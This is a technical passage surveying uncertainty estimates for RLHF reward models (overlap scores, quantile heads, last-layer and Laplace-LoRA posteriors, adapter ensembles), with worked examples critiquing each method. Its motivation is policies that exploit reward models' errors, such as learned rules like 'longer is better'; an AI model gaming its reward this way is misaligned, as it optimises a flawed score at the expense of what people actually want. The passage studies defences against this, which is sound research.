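The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and near 0 for distributions that barely overlap. A response's u is its average overlap with many other responses. During reinforcement learning, the program stores μ and s for each response the policy produces. Once it has more than 100 responses, it starts computing u by comparing each new response with up to a million of the most recent ones.

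The reasoning fits a ranking task but is awkward for a penalty on exploitation. Suppose every stored response has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| New response | Mean | Standard deviation | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Same mean, wide | 0 | 3 | 0.77 |
| High score, narrow | 6 | 1 | 0.01 |
| High score, wide | 6 | 3 | 0.31 |

The ordinary response gets the largest penalty. Of the high-scoring responses, the wide one gets a larger penalty than the narrow one, as it should. But subtracting u with λ = 1 increases the wide response's lead over the ordinary one from 6 points to 6.69. An overestimated response is likely to have an unusually high score, so this estimate can be lowest where a penalty is most needed. The effect weakens as the policy improves, because the stored responses then include other high-scoring ones. In the paper's training runs, the overlap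 also worked better as a penalty than s did.

To test whether PURM captures aleatoric uncertainty, Sun and colleagues reversed a share of the training labels. The average overlap rose until about half of the labels were reversed, then fell as the reversed preference became the consistent one. Neither an ensemble of five nor a multi-head model showed this pattern. The result doesn't show that s responds to noise, because when half of the labels are reversed at random, the data contains no preference to learn, so the means move together and the overlap rises even if s stays the same. The comparison with the other two models is also uneven, because Sun and colleagues measured the spread of scores for those models, not the overlap.

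### Quantiles instead of a bell curve

A normal distribution is symmetric and has one peak. If half of raters love a response and half hate it, the best-fitting normal curve peaks in the middle, where no rater's opinion lies. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) avoids this by predicting quantiles, which can describe a distribution of any shape.

For a quantile level q, a predicted value Q and a rating R, the loss is

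q · (R − Q) if R ≥ Q, and (1 − q) · (Q − R) if R < Q

At q = 0.05, the loss is 0.95 for each point a rating falls below the prediction and 0.05 for each point it falls above. The total loss is therefore lowest when about 5 percent of the ratings lie below the prediction.

Dorka keeps an 8-billion-parameter reward model frozen and computes its embeddings once. The training data covers 19 attributes from eight datasets, with up to 60,000 ratings per attribute. For each attribute, he fits a linear layer at each of 19 levels from 0.05 to 0.95, which makes 361 layers in all. A small network then reads the prompt and outputs weights g_m that sum to one, and the final quantiles are

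Q(q) = Σ_m g_m · Q_m(q)

He trains the weights on comparisons, using the mean of the final distribution as the score.

Adding quantiles in this way hides conflict between attributes. Suppose the two attributes have equal weights and a response is certain to score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. Every final quantile is then 0.5, and the spread is zero. Mixing the two distributions would give two peaks, at 0 and 1. The summed quantiles can show disagreement about how helpful a response is, but not that it is both helpful and harmful.

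Reinforcement learning could use a low quantile as the reward. Dorka uses the low quantiles only to report results, and trains the policy on a utility averaged over all 19:

U = E[ −e^(−k·r) ]

Here k > 0 sets how strongly low rewards count. With k = 2, a response worth 0 or 1 with equal probability has a utility of −0.57, while a response certainly worth 0.5 has a utility of −0.37. For a normal distribution, U ranks responses by μ − (k/2)·s², the same ranking as a penalized reward with λ = k/2 and the variance s² as u.

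Dorka says that the method models aleatoric uncertainty, and the loss supports this because the distribution of ratings minimizes it. But the method estimates that distribution from different responses with similar embeddings, so variation in quality that a linear layer can't explain also counts as spread, even if all raters would agree on each response. Dorka leaves training on several conflicting labels for the same response to future work.

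### Inferring the standard from demonstrations

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes variational in-context reward modeling (ICRM), which reduces uncertainty by giving the reward model examples of the preference it should apply. The input contains K demonstrations, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, followed by the response to be scored. Changing the demonstrations changes the scores without changing the model's weights.

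The model outputs a utility m and a confidence c for each response. For a pair, these define a beta distribution (a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1) for the probability p that response 1 beats response 2:

p ~ Beta( p̄·n, (1 − p̄)·n ), where p̄ = σ(m₁ − m₂) and n = log(1 + e^(c₁)) + log(1 + e^(c₂)) + 1

The mean p̄ is the usual Bradley-Terry probability, and the concentration n determines how tightly the distribution clusters around it. The posterior is therefore over a preference probability for a pair, and the reward of a single response has no distribution of its own. For a pair in which response 1 won, the loss is

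−E[ log p ] + w · KL( Beta(p̄n, (1−p̄)n) ‖ uniform ), with w = w₀/K

The first term rewards a correct prediction. The second term pulls the distribution towards the uniform one, in which all probabilities are equally likely. This pull weakens as the number of demonstrations grows.

Hong and colleagues prove that the loss for a single pair has one minimum, at n = 2 + 1/w and p̄ = (1 + 1/w)/(2 + 1/w). With w₀ = 0.1, one demonstration gives a concentration of 12 and a predicted probability of 92 percent, while sixteen give 162 and 99 percent. Neither value goes to its limit, which they present as protection against overconfidence. But the best concentration depends only on the number of demonstrations, even when raters disagree. If a share f of similar pairs favours response 1, the best distribution is Beta(1 + f/w, 1 + (1−f)/w), and its concentration is again 2 + 1/w. Any difference in n between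 two pairs with the same number of demonstrations must come from imperfect fitting, so n is a poor candidate for u.

The demonstrations do reduce uncertainty about which standard applies, which is part of the hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe. On RM-Bench, another test of reward models, average accuracy rose from 60.5 percent with one demonstration to 70.8 percent with 64. Hong and colleagues also reversed the preference in a share of the demonstrations and measured the share of new moral dilemmas on which the model followed the reversed preference. The two shares would ideally be equal, but they differed on average by 9.9 percentage points with 8 demonstrations and 7.6 with 64. In a similar test on safety data with 32 demonstrations, the difference was 10 points with the full loss. Without the KL term it was 25 points, about the same as for an ordinary Bradley-Terry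 model trained with demonstrations (26), so the KL term did more for calibration than the beta distribution.

### What happens far from the training data

All of these losses are sums over training examples, so they don't directly constrain the predicted spread for a response unlike any of those examples. The model extrapolates that spread from whatever pattern fits the training data.

In a mean-and-variance head, the log of the predicted standard deviation, log s, is a linear function of the embedding. Suppose log s averages 0 on the training data and rises by 0.5 per unit of distance in some direction. Six units out, the predicted standard deviation is about 20 in that direction and about 0.05 in the opposite one, though the responses are equally unfamiliar. In Dorka's model, the difference between the 0.95 and 0.05 quantiles, rather than its log, is linear in the embedding. Unless this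 difference is constant, it becomes negative far enough out in one direction, which puts the 0.05 quantile above the 0.95 quantile.

*RewardUQ* accordingly classifies mean-and-variance models as estimates of aleatoric uncertainty and leaves them out of its comparison of methods. Lou and colleagues agree that the head is designed to capture aleatoric uncertainty, which is why they added the ensemble. But they also report that a single URM predicts much larger variances on unfamiliar inputs, and they recommend using the variance to filter those inputs out. The unfamiliar examples they list are three correctly answered multiplication problems, such as 233 × 6124, which they compare with three training examples. These results show that the predicted variance can rise on unfamiliar inputs, as it should, perhaps because the problems resemble training examples with noisy ratings. But three multiplication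 problems are weak evidence about other kinds of response.

They also found that predictions with low uncertainty were more accurate on about 2,000 held-out prompts. Those prompts come from the same source as the training data, where the head does have a training signal.

Sun and colleagues make the stronger claim that PURM also captures epistemic uncertainty. They measured the average overlap on ordinary chat data and on five unfamiliar datasets, two in mathematics and one each in law, Chinese and Japanese. The overlap was higher on all five, while an ensemble and a multi-head model gave similar uncertainties everywhere. This is broader evidence than the multiplication test, but they computed the overlap between responses within each dataset. If the reward model can't separate good Japanese answers from bad ones, it will give them similar means, and their distributions will overlap whatever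 the predicted spread. The overlap might therefore help identify a whole dataset on which the model can't separate good responses from bad ones. But a single unfamiliar response with a mistakenly high score would still have a low overlap with the rest, unless its predicted spread were also large.

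## Uncertainty computed from the final layer

The last step of a reward model is a weighted sum, r̂(x,y) = φᵀe(x,y). If the embedding e captures everything relevant and only the weights φ are uncertain, linear model theory gives a formula for the uncertainty of any score. The formula needs no further training, only the embeddings of the preference data. Its value falls as data accumulates, so it estimates epistemic uncertainty. It is normally larger on unfamiliar responses, whereas a predicted spread there depends on how the head extrapolates.

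### From uncertain weights to an uncertain score

The derivation is simplest for ratings. Suppose the rating of response i is φ*ᵀe_i plus independent noise with standard deviation s, where φ* stands for the true weights. Ridge regression picks the φ̂ that minimizes the sum of squared errors plus τ‖φ‖², where τ is the prior precision. Define

M = τI + Σ_i e_i e_iᵀ

Each training embedding e_i adds e_i e_iᵀ to M, which increases M only in the direction of e_i. If the prior on φ is normal with covariance s²I/τ, the covariance of φ given the ratings is s²M⁻¹. The score of a new response with embedding e then has a standard deviation of s·√(eᵀM⁻¹e). This is small in directions that the training embeddings cover well. In a direction orthogonal to all of them, it is s/√τ per unit length of e, the same as under the prior.

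The same expression gives a worst-case bound. Suppose that, with probability 1 − δ,

√( (φ̂ − φ*)ᵀ M (φ̂ − φ*) ) ≤ b

This confines φ* to an ellipsoid around φ̂ that is narrow where data is plentiful. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, no score can then be off by more than b·√(eᵀM⁻¹e). Zhang, Ton and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use this bound as the uncertainty estimate for a reward model:

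u(x,y) = b · √( e(x,y)ᵀ M⁻¹ e(x,y) )

Their M sums over both responses in every comparison. For any one response, some weights in the ellipsoid make the error exactly u. Different responses need different weights, so in general no single reward function has an error of u on every response. Their adversarial training objective makes use of this.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The embedding of a real reward model changes during training, so its errors can't come from φ alone. Zhang, Ton and colleagues address this with a theorem. If the network is infinitely wide and its neural tangent kernel matrix is positive definite, then with probability 1 − δ

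|r*(x,y) − r̂(x,y)| ≤ b · √( e(x,y)ᵀ M⁻¹ e(x,y) ) + constant

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. As a network gets wider, each weight has to change less to fit the data, and in the limit of infinite width the output becomes a linear function of those changes. If the kernel matrix for a set of inputs is positive definite, no input's gradient is a linear combination of the others', so the network can fit any rewards on those inputs.

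Under these assumptions, the true reward equals φ*ᵀe(x,y) plus a correction for how the inner layers would have to change. The constant is the proof's upper bound on this correction. Zhang, Ton and colleagues leave the constant out of u because adding the same number to every response's uncertainty doesn't affect comparisons. But the correction itself differs between responses, so a response can have a small u and still have a large error from the inner layers.

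The theorem adapts a result from *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2020). In a contextual bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses one of several options and observes a noisy reward for that option only. Xu and colleagues add u to the predicted reward to encourage the program to try uncertain options, whereas a penalty against reward exploitation subtracts u. They prove the linear form of the reward only for the options in their dataset, but a policy generates responses that aren't in any dataset. Their confidence region also includes a term for the bias of a learned embedding, which the version for reward models lacks.

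The width condition cannot be met in practice. With the two hidden layers and 100 rounds between retrainings that Xu and colleagues used in their experiments, one of their lemmas requires layers more than 10⁴⁰ units wide. Their layers had 2,000 units, and the method still did well. The theorem is therefore more a motivation for the method than a guarantee that it works. Zhang, Ton and colleagues defend the assumptions by pointing to earlier work that successfully described the fine-tuning of language models with the same kind of kernel.

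### Comparisons reveal only differences

A more practical problem is that preference data consists of comparisons, while M treats each response as separately rated. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of a label is σ(φᵀ(e⁺ − e⁻)), so anything the two embeddings share cancels out.

Suppose the embedding has two coordinates. The first is 1 for a detailed answer and 0 for a brief one, and the second is 1 for French and −1 for English. The data contains 100 comparisons, each between a detailed answer and a brief one in the same language, with half in French and half in English. The detailed answer's embedding minus the brief one's is always (1,0), so the probability of the labels doesn't depend on the weight on language. Yet with τ = 1, M has 101 and 201 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With b = 1, u is about 0.10 for a unit step along the detail axis and 0.07 for one along the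 language axis, so the effect of language looks better known than the effect of detail.

The proof of the theorem does not account for this. Its bound on the weights comes from a result for labels that each depend on a single embedding. If the true weight on language is 1 and the fitted weight is 0, b would have to be at least 14 to cover the error, and each additional comparison of the same kind would raise that minimum.

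The Bayesian linear head, one of the methods that *RewardUQ* compares, uses a matrix that fits the data. Give φ a normal prior with covariance I/τ and approximate its posterior by a normal distribution around the fitted weights, with the inverse curvature of the loss as its covariance. Differentiating −log σ(φᵀ(e⁺ − e⁻)) twice gives the curvature from one comparison, and adding up all comparisons gives

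H = τI + Σ_i σ′(m_i) · (e_i⁺ − e_i⁻)(e_i⁺ − e_i⁻)ᵀ

u(x,y) = √( e(x,y)ᵀ H⁻¹ e(x,y) )

Here m_i = r̂(x_i,y_i⁺) − r̂(x_i,y_i⁻) is the preferred response's lead in score, and σ′(m) = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) is the slope of the logistic curve at that margin. The slope is 0.25 when the scores are equal and 0.045 when they are three points apart. A comparison with a nearly certain outcome does little to narrow down φ, because many different weights predict that outcome almost equally well.

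| Matrix | u for a unit step in detail | u for a unit step in language |
|---|---|---|
| Single embeddings (M) | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Differences, no slope weights | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Differences, slope weights at a margin of 3 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

Both matrices built from differences assign the language axis its full prior uncertainty, but that alone doesn't make the penalty discourage a change of language. A brief French answer has the embedding (0,1) and a brief English one (0,−1). Both have u = 1, so the penalty stays the same when a policy switches from one to the other.

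*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) subtracts a reference vector v from every embedding before computing the uncertainty. In its example, two responses have embeddings (1,1) and (1,0). The uncertainty of the first response on its own grows without limit as τ approaches zero, but its uncertainty relative to the second stays below 1. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao recommend using the most common embedding in the data as v. In the language example, taking v from an answer to the same prompt works better. With the brief French answer as the reference for a French prompt, u is 0.43 for the detailed French answer and 2 for the brief English one. The formula in *RewardUQ* has no reference vector.

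The prior precision also needs care because it determines u in directions where the comparisons provide no information. As written, *RewardUQ* averages the training loss over the n comparisons but sums over them in H, with the same regularizer in both places. The regularizer in H would have to be n times as large for the fitted weights and H to describe the same posterior. With 62,000 comparisons and a regularizer of 0.01, a unit step in a direction where the comparisons provide no information has u = 10 under the published formula and u = 0.04 with the larger regularizer.

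### Dropping the slope weights

The slopes depend on the fitted weights φ. In active learning, where a program chooses which comparisons people should label next, φ changes after every batch and the whole sum has to be recomputed. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) therefore replaces H with the unweighted matrix of differences, which can be updated by adding a term for each new comparison, and notes that its theoretical result still holds. *RewardUQ* does the same to keep its evaluation practical. This shortcut is less necessary for a penalty on exploitation, because the preference data and the reward model are normally fixed by the time the policy is optimized, so the slopes can be computed in one pass over the data.

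The theory survives because it replaces every slope with the smallest possible one and moves it into the constant b. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for comparisons with a fixed embedding. When data dominates the regularizer, the width it gives for the lead in a typical training comparison is about

C · d / (γ√n)

where C is an unspecified constant, d is the length of the embedding and γ is the smallest slope, taken at the largest score allowed. For 4,096 numbers per embedding, 100,000 comparisons and scores between −3 and 3, this comes to about 290 points even if C is 1, though no lead can exceed 6. The Bayesian head's standard deviation for the same comparison is between 0.4 and 1 if the margins lie between 0 and 3. Zhang, Ton and colleagues don't calculate b from their theorem either. They choose b² from 1, 5, 10 and 15 according to how uncertainty and validation reward behave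 during policy training, so u no longer has a known probability attached.

Omitting the slopes does harm because it reduces u by a larger factor in some directions than in others. In the example, it reduces u from 0.43 to 0.10 along the detail axis and leaves it at 1 along the language axis. It understates u most in directions where one side nearly always won in training, which are the directions in which a reward model learns exploitable rules such as "longer is better".

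The unweighted formula gives at most about half the posterior standard deviation, even where many comparisons are evenly matched, because no slope exceeds 0.25. *RewardUQ* places the confidence bounds of its Bayesian head half of u above and below the score, whereas it uses two standard deviations for its ensembles of heads. In well-covered directions, the Bayesian head's bounds are therefore at most about a quarter of a posterior standard deviation from the score.

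The slopes can also be misleading if the margins are wrong. Suppose the reward model has memorized its training pairs and scores every winner six points above the loser. The slope is then 0.0025, and 100 comparisons reduce u along the detail axis only from 1 to 0.89, no matter how informative the labels were.

### How the estimate grows with distance

With any of these matrices, doubling the distance from the origin doubles u. The predicted reward is also linear, so a penalty on u has limited effect when the reward model extrapolates a rule too far. For example, if the reward rises by 3 points per unit of detail and u rises by 0.43, then r̂ − λu keeps rising for every λ below about 7, no matter how far the policy goes. With the unweighted matrix, the threshold is about 30. A penalty on the variance u² would eventually overtake the reward because it grows with the square of the distance.

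Zhang, Ton and colleagues also tried Gaussian processes, which define uncertainty through the similarity k(e,e′) between two embeddings:

u² = k(e,e) − k(e,E) · [ K + s²I ]⁻¹ · k(E,e)

E stands for a set of training embeddings, here 2,000 chosen at random, K for the similarities among them and s² for the noise variance. With k(e,e′) = eᵀe′ this reduces to the Bayesian linear regression for ratings above. The more common choice is

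k(e,e′) = exp( −‖e − e′‖² / (2ℓ²) )

where ℓ is a length scale. A response far from all 2,000 embeddings then has similarities near zero, and u approaches its maximum of 1. It stops growing there, so a policy that has already moved several length scales away pays nothing more for moving further.

### What it costs

The method stores one d × d inverse matrix, M⁻¹. The 7-billion-parameter reward model used by Zhang, Ton and colleagues has embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so M⁻¹ has about 17 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes at four bytes each. Evaluating u for a response takes about 17 million multiplications. The forward pass that produces the embedding takes roughly 7 billion multiplications per token, or 3.6 trillion for a 512-token response. This is about 200,000 times as many as evaluating u.

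Building the matrix requires running the reward model once over the preference data to collect the embeddings. Inverting it takes on the order of d³ operations, or 69 billion, about as many as the network uses to process ten tokens. The slope weights add almost no computation, because the same pass produces the margins.

### Ensembles of small heads

The final layer can also be nonlinear. An ensemble can train several small networks, or heads, on the embeddings of one frozen network and use the standard deviation of their scores as u. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, the heads have about 11 million weights in total, so scoring a response with all of them takes slightly less computation than evaluating the formula with M⁻¹. Using 20 heads also reduces the relative error of the variance to 32 percent, according to the formula of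 Hahami and colleagues.

Heads that share an embedding and a training set can easily become too similar, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues feared. *RewardUQ* counters this in the loss. For head k, with weights θ_k and random initial weights θ_k⁰, the loss is

Bradley-Terry loss + (c₁/p) · ‖θ_k − θ_k⁰‖² + (c₂/n) · Σ ( r̂_k(x,y⁺) + r̂_k(x,y⁻) )²

where p is the number of weights in the head, and c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the two added terms.

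The c₁ term pulls each head towards its own random starting point. In the language example, with linear heads, the comparisons push every head towards a similar weight on detail but don't affect the weight on language. Each head keeps its initial language weight, so the heads disagree about language. Ordinary weight decay would pull all the language weights to zero, removing that disagreement even though the comparisons provide no data about language.

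The c₂ term centres the scores around zero, as Eisenstein and colleagues proposed. This is like adding a label that the two scores in each pair sum to zero. The sum is the detail weight plus twice the language weight for a pair of French answers, and the detail weight minus twice the language weight for an English pair. Keeping both sums near zero forces the language weight towards zero in every head. Centring can therefore remove real disagreement between heads about any feature that the two responses in each training pair share, even if a policy is free to change that feature.

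*RewardUQ* tuned the pull towards the initial weights and the centring term separately for each of ten base models. The best setting omitted the pull for two models and centring for three, but never omitted both. This suggests that the pull also keeps the overall level of the scores from drifting, which would make centring less essential than *RewardUQ* presents it.

### Does the embedding contain what matters?

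Every method in this section treats the embedding as given. Zhang, Ton and colleagues argue that the embedding should generalize well because it comes from a network trained on vast amounts of text. They consider the output weights φ a more likely source of error because these are learned only from the preference data.

They cite experiments in which researchers kept a trained network and refitted only its last layer. When the new data lacked a misleading correlation found in the original data, the refitted networks relied on that correlation much less. In another experiment, on language models fine-tuned with a weaker model's noisy labels, a last layer fitted to correct labels still performed well. These results support the claim that good output weights exist for such embeddings, but they don't show that an unfamiliar response will have an unfamiliar embedding, which u also requires. If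 a reward model gives nearly the same embedding to a correct answer and to one with a false date, the two get nearly the same score and nearly the same u, whatever the choice of M or H.

Reward training may make this worse. It adjusts the embedding to predict preferences, so the embedding can lose features that didn't help on the training pairs. A response that is unusual only in such a feature would look ordinary in the final layer. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes a fixed embedding, although developers commonly train it together with the output weights.

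*RewardUQ* offers some evidence on how much the embedding matters. It tested the Bayesian linear head and the ensemble of small heads on frozen general-purpose Qwen 3 models and on frozen Qwen 3 models that had already been fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The main measure rises when a model ranks a pair correctly with confidence intervals that don't overlap, and falls when it ranks a pair wrongly with equal confidence.

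The Bayesian head and the small heads both scored clearly better on the networks already tuned for rewards. On the general-purpose networks, they fell behind methods that also fine-tune the inner layers. The Bayesian head had the best score in most settings, but the small heads beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 comparisons. So a final-layer estimate works better when the embedding already represents human preferences. However, the test used fixed pairs from RewardBench and did not include responses from a policy trained to exploit the score.

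Extending the formula to the inner layers would require a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the network, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for 7 billion weights. Xu and colleagues compared their last-layer method with one that covers the whole network, using small networks on three classification datasets. To make the whole-network method feasible, they had to keep only the diagonal of the matrix. It still took 2.6 to 24 times as long as the last-layer method and chose worse options. They suggest that the diagonal approximation may partly explain the worse choices, so the comparison doesn't show that uncertainty in the inner layers is unimportant.

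## Bayesian low-rank adapters and the Laplace approximation

A final-layer formula treats the embedding as known, so it ignores uncertainty about the layers that produce it. Modeling uncertainty in every weight of those layers is impractical. But developers often fine-tune a reward model by training only a low-rank adapter (LoRA) and freezing everything else, which leaves far fewer weights to model. A probability distribution over the adapter's weights gives an uncertainty estimate that includes the inner layers.

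### What an adapter changes

A frozen weight matrix W₀ turns an input vector z into W₀z. LoRA adds a correction:

h = W₀z + BAz

The matrix A compresses the input to r numbers, and B expands them to the size of the output. With r = 8 and a 4096 × 4096 matrix W₀, A and B together have 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 weights, or 0.4 percent of the 16.8 million in W₀.

Training usually starts with small random numbers in A and zeros in B, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes. The product BA is then zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original.

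### Deriving the variance of a reward

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, introduced a method called Laplace-LoRA for question answering. A year later, three of the four authors and several others applied it to reward models. Let θ stand for all the adapter weights, and let m_i(θ) be the preferred response's lead in comparison i. With a normal prior of mean zero and variance 1/τ on each weight, the log posterior is, apart from a constant,

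L(θ) = Σ_i log σ( m_i(θ) ) − (τ/2)·‖θ‖²

Training with matching weight decay finds a maximum θ̂, the posterior mode. The gradient of L is zero there, so a second-order expansion has no linear term:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) − ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂)

Here H is the curvature, the matrix of second derivatives of −L. The exponential of this quadratic is a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance Σ = H⁻¹. In directions where the curvature is high, small changes to the weights make the fit much worse, so the distribution is narrow.

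A network's exact curvature can be negative in some directions, which would imply a negative variance. The method therefore uses the Fisher information, which is never negative. For comparisons this gives

H = τI + Σ_i σ′(m_i) · j_i j_iᵀ

where j_i is the gradient of the lead m_i with respect to θ. (As printed in both papers, the formula for Σ has the wrong sign on τ.)

The last step replaces the network by its linear approximation around θ̂. If J is the gradient of one response's score, written as a row, then

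r̂_θ(x,y) ≈ r̂_θ̂(x,y) + J(θ − θ̂), so the reward has variance Λ(x,y) = J Σ Jᵀ

and u = √Λ. If θ contained only the output weights φ, J would be the embedding and this would be the Bayesian linear head again, a version that *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses with about 512 parameters. For the uncertainty of a lead over a reference response, the difference between the two gradients replaces J.

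Suppose A and B are single numbers, a and b, and a detailed answer scores b·a more than a brief one. Raters preferred the detailed answer in 74 of 100 comparisons, and τ = 1. The posterior mode is close to a = b = 1, where the slope σ′ is 0.197 and J = (1, 1). H has 20.7 on its diagonal and 19.7 elsewhere, which gives Λ = 0.050. The estimated score difference is therefore 1, with a standard deviation of √Λ ≈ 0.22.

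The same example shows why the network should be linearized. Raising b and lowering a by the same amount t turns the product into 1 − t². To first order the lead doesn't change, so the data adds no curvature in this direction and the Gaussian keeps the prior's standard deviation of 1, which corresponds to t = 0.71. Weights sampled one standard deviation away in this direction give a lead of only 0.5, although the data determines the lead to within 0.22. The linear approximation correctly adds no variance for this direction. Real adapters have such directions too, because multiplying B by any invertible r × r matrix and A by its inverse leaves BA unchanged. This may be one reason why linearized predictions usually work better than sampled weights, a pattern Yang and colleagues note in the 2023 paper.

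### Making the curvature small enough

For the 65,536 weights on one matrix, H has about 4.3 billion entries, which take 17 gigabytes at four bytes each. The adapters in the 2023 experiments had about 6 million weights across a 7-billion-parameter model, so the full H would take about 144 terabytes.

Laplace-LoRA first treats A and B as separate layers and keeps only the curvature within each layer. In the two-weight example, leaving out the entries that link a and b raises Λ from 0.050 to 0.097. With k layers that contribute equally, this approximation can overstate the variance of a well-determined score by up to a factor of k, but it gives the correct variance for a completely undetermined score. It therefore reduces the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar responses.

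The block for A alone still has about a billion entries. If g is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to a layer's output, the gradient for its weights is the outer product g zᵀ. The Fisher block is an average of (z zᵀ) ⊗ (g gᵀ), where the Kronecker product P ⊗ Q replaces each entry of P by that entry times Q. The Kronecker-factored approximation averages the two parts separately:

mean[ (z zᵀ) ⊗ (g gᵀ) ] ≈ mean[ z zᵀ ] ⊗ mean[ g gᵀ ]

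This holds if z zᵀ and g gᵀ are uncorrelated across the training data. Suppose that long answers produce large inputs to some weight, and that the reward model is confident about pairs of long answers. Half of the examples have a squared input of 9 and a slope of 0.045, and the rest have a squared input of 1 and a slope of 0.25. The true average curvature is 0.33, but the product of the averages is 0.74. The approximation therefore overstates how well the data determine the weight, and u is too small for long answers.

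Another risk with preference data is that a program may build the factors from individual responses instead of the differences j_i. Features the responses share, such as the language of the answer, then wrongly look well determined, as they did with the single-embedding matrix M.

For A, the two factors measure 4096 × 4096 and 8 × 8, so the larger one is as big as the frozen matrix. Yang and colleagues keep only its leading directions, 10 in the settings they give, and update them with each new vector so that the full factor never has to exist. For each layer ℓ, with J_ℓ the part of J that belongs to it, the variance is

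Λ_ℓ = (1/τ) · [ ‖J_ℓ‖² − J_ℓ V (τI + VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀ J_ℓᵀ ]

and Λ is the sum over layers. The columns of V are the retained directions of curvature, at most 8 × 10 = 80 for a layer with 32,768 weights. The first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is the reduction due to the data. In every other direction the formula behaves as if there were no data. A response whose gradient lies mostly outside the 80 directions therefore has u ≈ ‖J‖/√τ, which reflects how sensitive its score is to the adapter more than how unfamiliar the response is.

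The prior precision τ thus sets the scale of much of u. The 2023 method chooses the τ that maximizes the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. The Laplace approximation also provides this probability, and the choice requires no held-out data. Because the penalty multiplies u by λ, tuning λ can compensate for much of an error in τ.

### Applying it to a reward model

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang and colleagues ran the gold-proxy experiment with a 70-million-parameter proxy, which they fine-tuned with LoRA before computing the curvature. The Laplace step comes after training and leaves θ̂ unchanged, so the reward model keeps its scores and accuracy. Developers can therefore add the uncertainty estimate to an existing adapter. Using the estimate to penalize the reward reduced overoptimization in best-of-N sampling.

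The extra work before optimization is small, and the curvature has to be computed only once for a reward model. In the 2023 study, accumulating the curvature ten times while fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model added 2 to 14 percent to the running time and 1 to 5 percent to the memory use.

Yang and colleagues also combine the method with an ensemble. They train n proxies with different seeds and compute a variance Λ_i for each. Treating the n rewards as independent, they give the average reward the variance

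(1/n²) · Σ_i Λ_i

This formula leaves out the disagreement between the members. If three members score a response at 1, 2 and 6, each with a variance of 0.3, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.32. Treating the members as equally plausible reward functions gives a variance of (1/n)·Σ_i Λ_i plus the variance of the scores, which makes the standard deviation 2.23. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because the members share their training data and base network. Under the formula, adding members reduces u towards zero even if they all make the same mistake.

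### Ensembles of adapters

A more direct approach is to train several adapters on one frozen network and use the spread of their scores as the uncertainty estimate. However, the scores tend to be too similar. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* that plain adapter ensembles did not estimate uncertainty well. They suspect this is because each adapter learns only an update to the same weights.

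The usual initialization also makes the members likely to agree. B starts at zero, so all members begin as the same function and the first training step changes only B. If G is the loss gradient for the full matrix and η is the step size, BA becomes −ηGAᵀA after that step. Averaged over random choices of A, AᵀA is a multiple of the identity, so each member on average takes the same step as ordinary fine-tuning, up to scale. The random differences between members are large within one matrix but partly average out over the many matrices that an adapter modifies.

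Zhai and colleagues add a term to training that rewards diversity. They stack the A matrices of all N members into one matrix 𝐀 with N·r rows. If the members are identical, its rank is at most r, and if their rows are all linearly independent, its rank is N·r. Rank is hard to optimize directly, so they use the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, and maximize

log-likelihood of the labels + w · ‖𝐀‖_* / ‖𝐀‖_F

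Dividing by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) prevents the weights from simply growing. With five members of rank 8, this ratio is at most √8 ≈ 2.8 if the members are identical and at most √40 ≈ 6.3 otherwise.

But 40 random rows of 4,096 numbers are already nearly orthogonal, so the ratio starts at about 99.9 percent of its maximum. The term can therefore only keep the A matrices from becoming more alike during training. It also doesn't directly constrain the scores, so members with very different A matrices can still compute similar rewards.

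How the members are fitted to the labels may matter as much. The log-likelihood uses their average score, so if one member scores the winner 5 points above the loser and another scores it 1 point below, the loss is the same as if both scored it 2 points above. This part of the objective therefore doesn't make the members agree on familiar responses, and u is low there only if they do.

With Llama-2-7B as the base model, an ensemble of five diverse adapters reached 72.0 percent accuracy on a dataset of human judgements of helpfulness, compared with 71.0 percent for five plain adapters and 68.5 percent for full fine-tuning. On summaries, with a much smaller base model, the two ensembles tied at 69.7 percent. Zhai and colleagues also report slightly better calibration on the helpfulness data. However, their calibration errors are all close to 0.5, which is hard to interpret because a model that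 is right 72 percent of the time and always gives 50 percent confidence would have an error of only 0.22.

### Dropout and learned distributions

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one adapter. During training, dropout randomly sets a share p of a layer's inputs to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). Developers normally switch it off after training. If they leave it on and score a response several times, the scores vary, and their spread serves as u. In a well-known interpretation, these random masks are draws from an approximate posterior.

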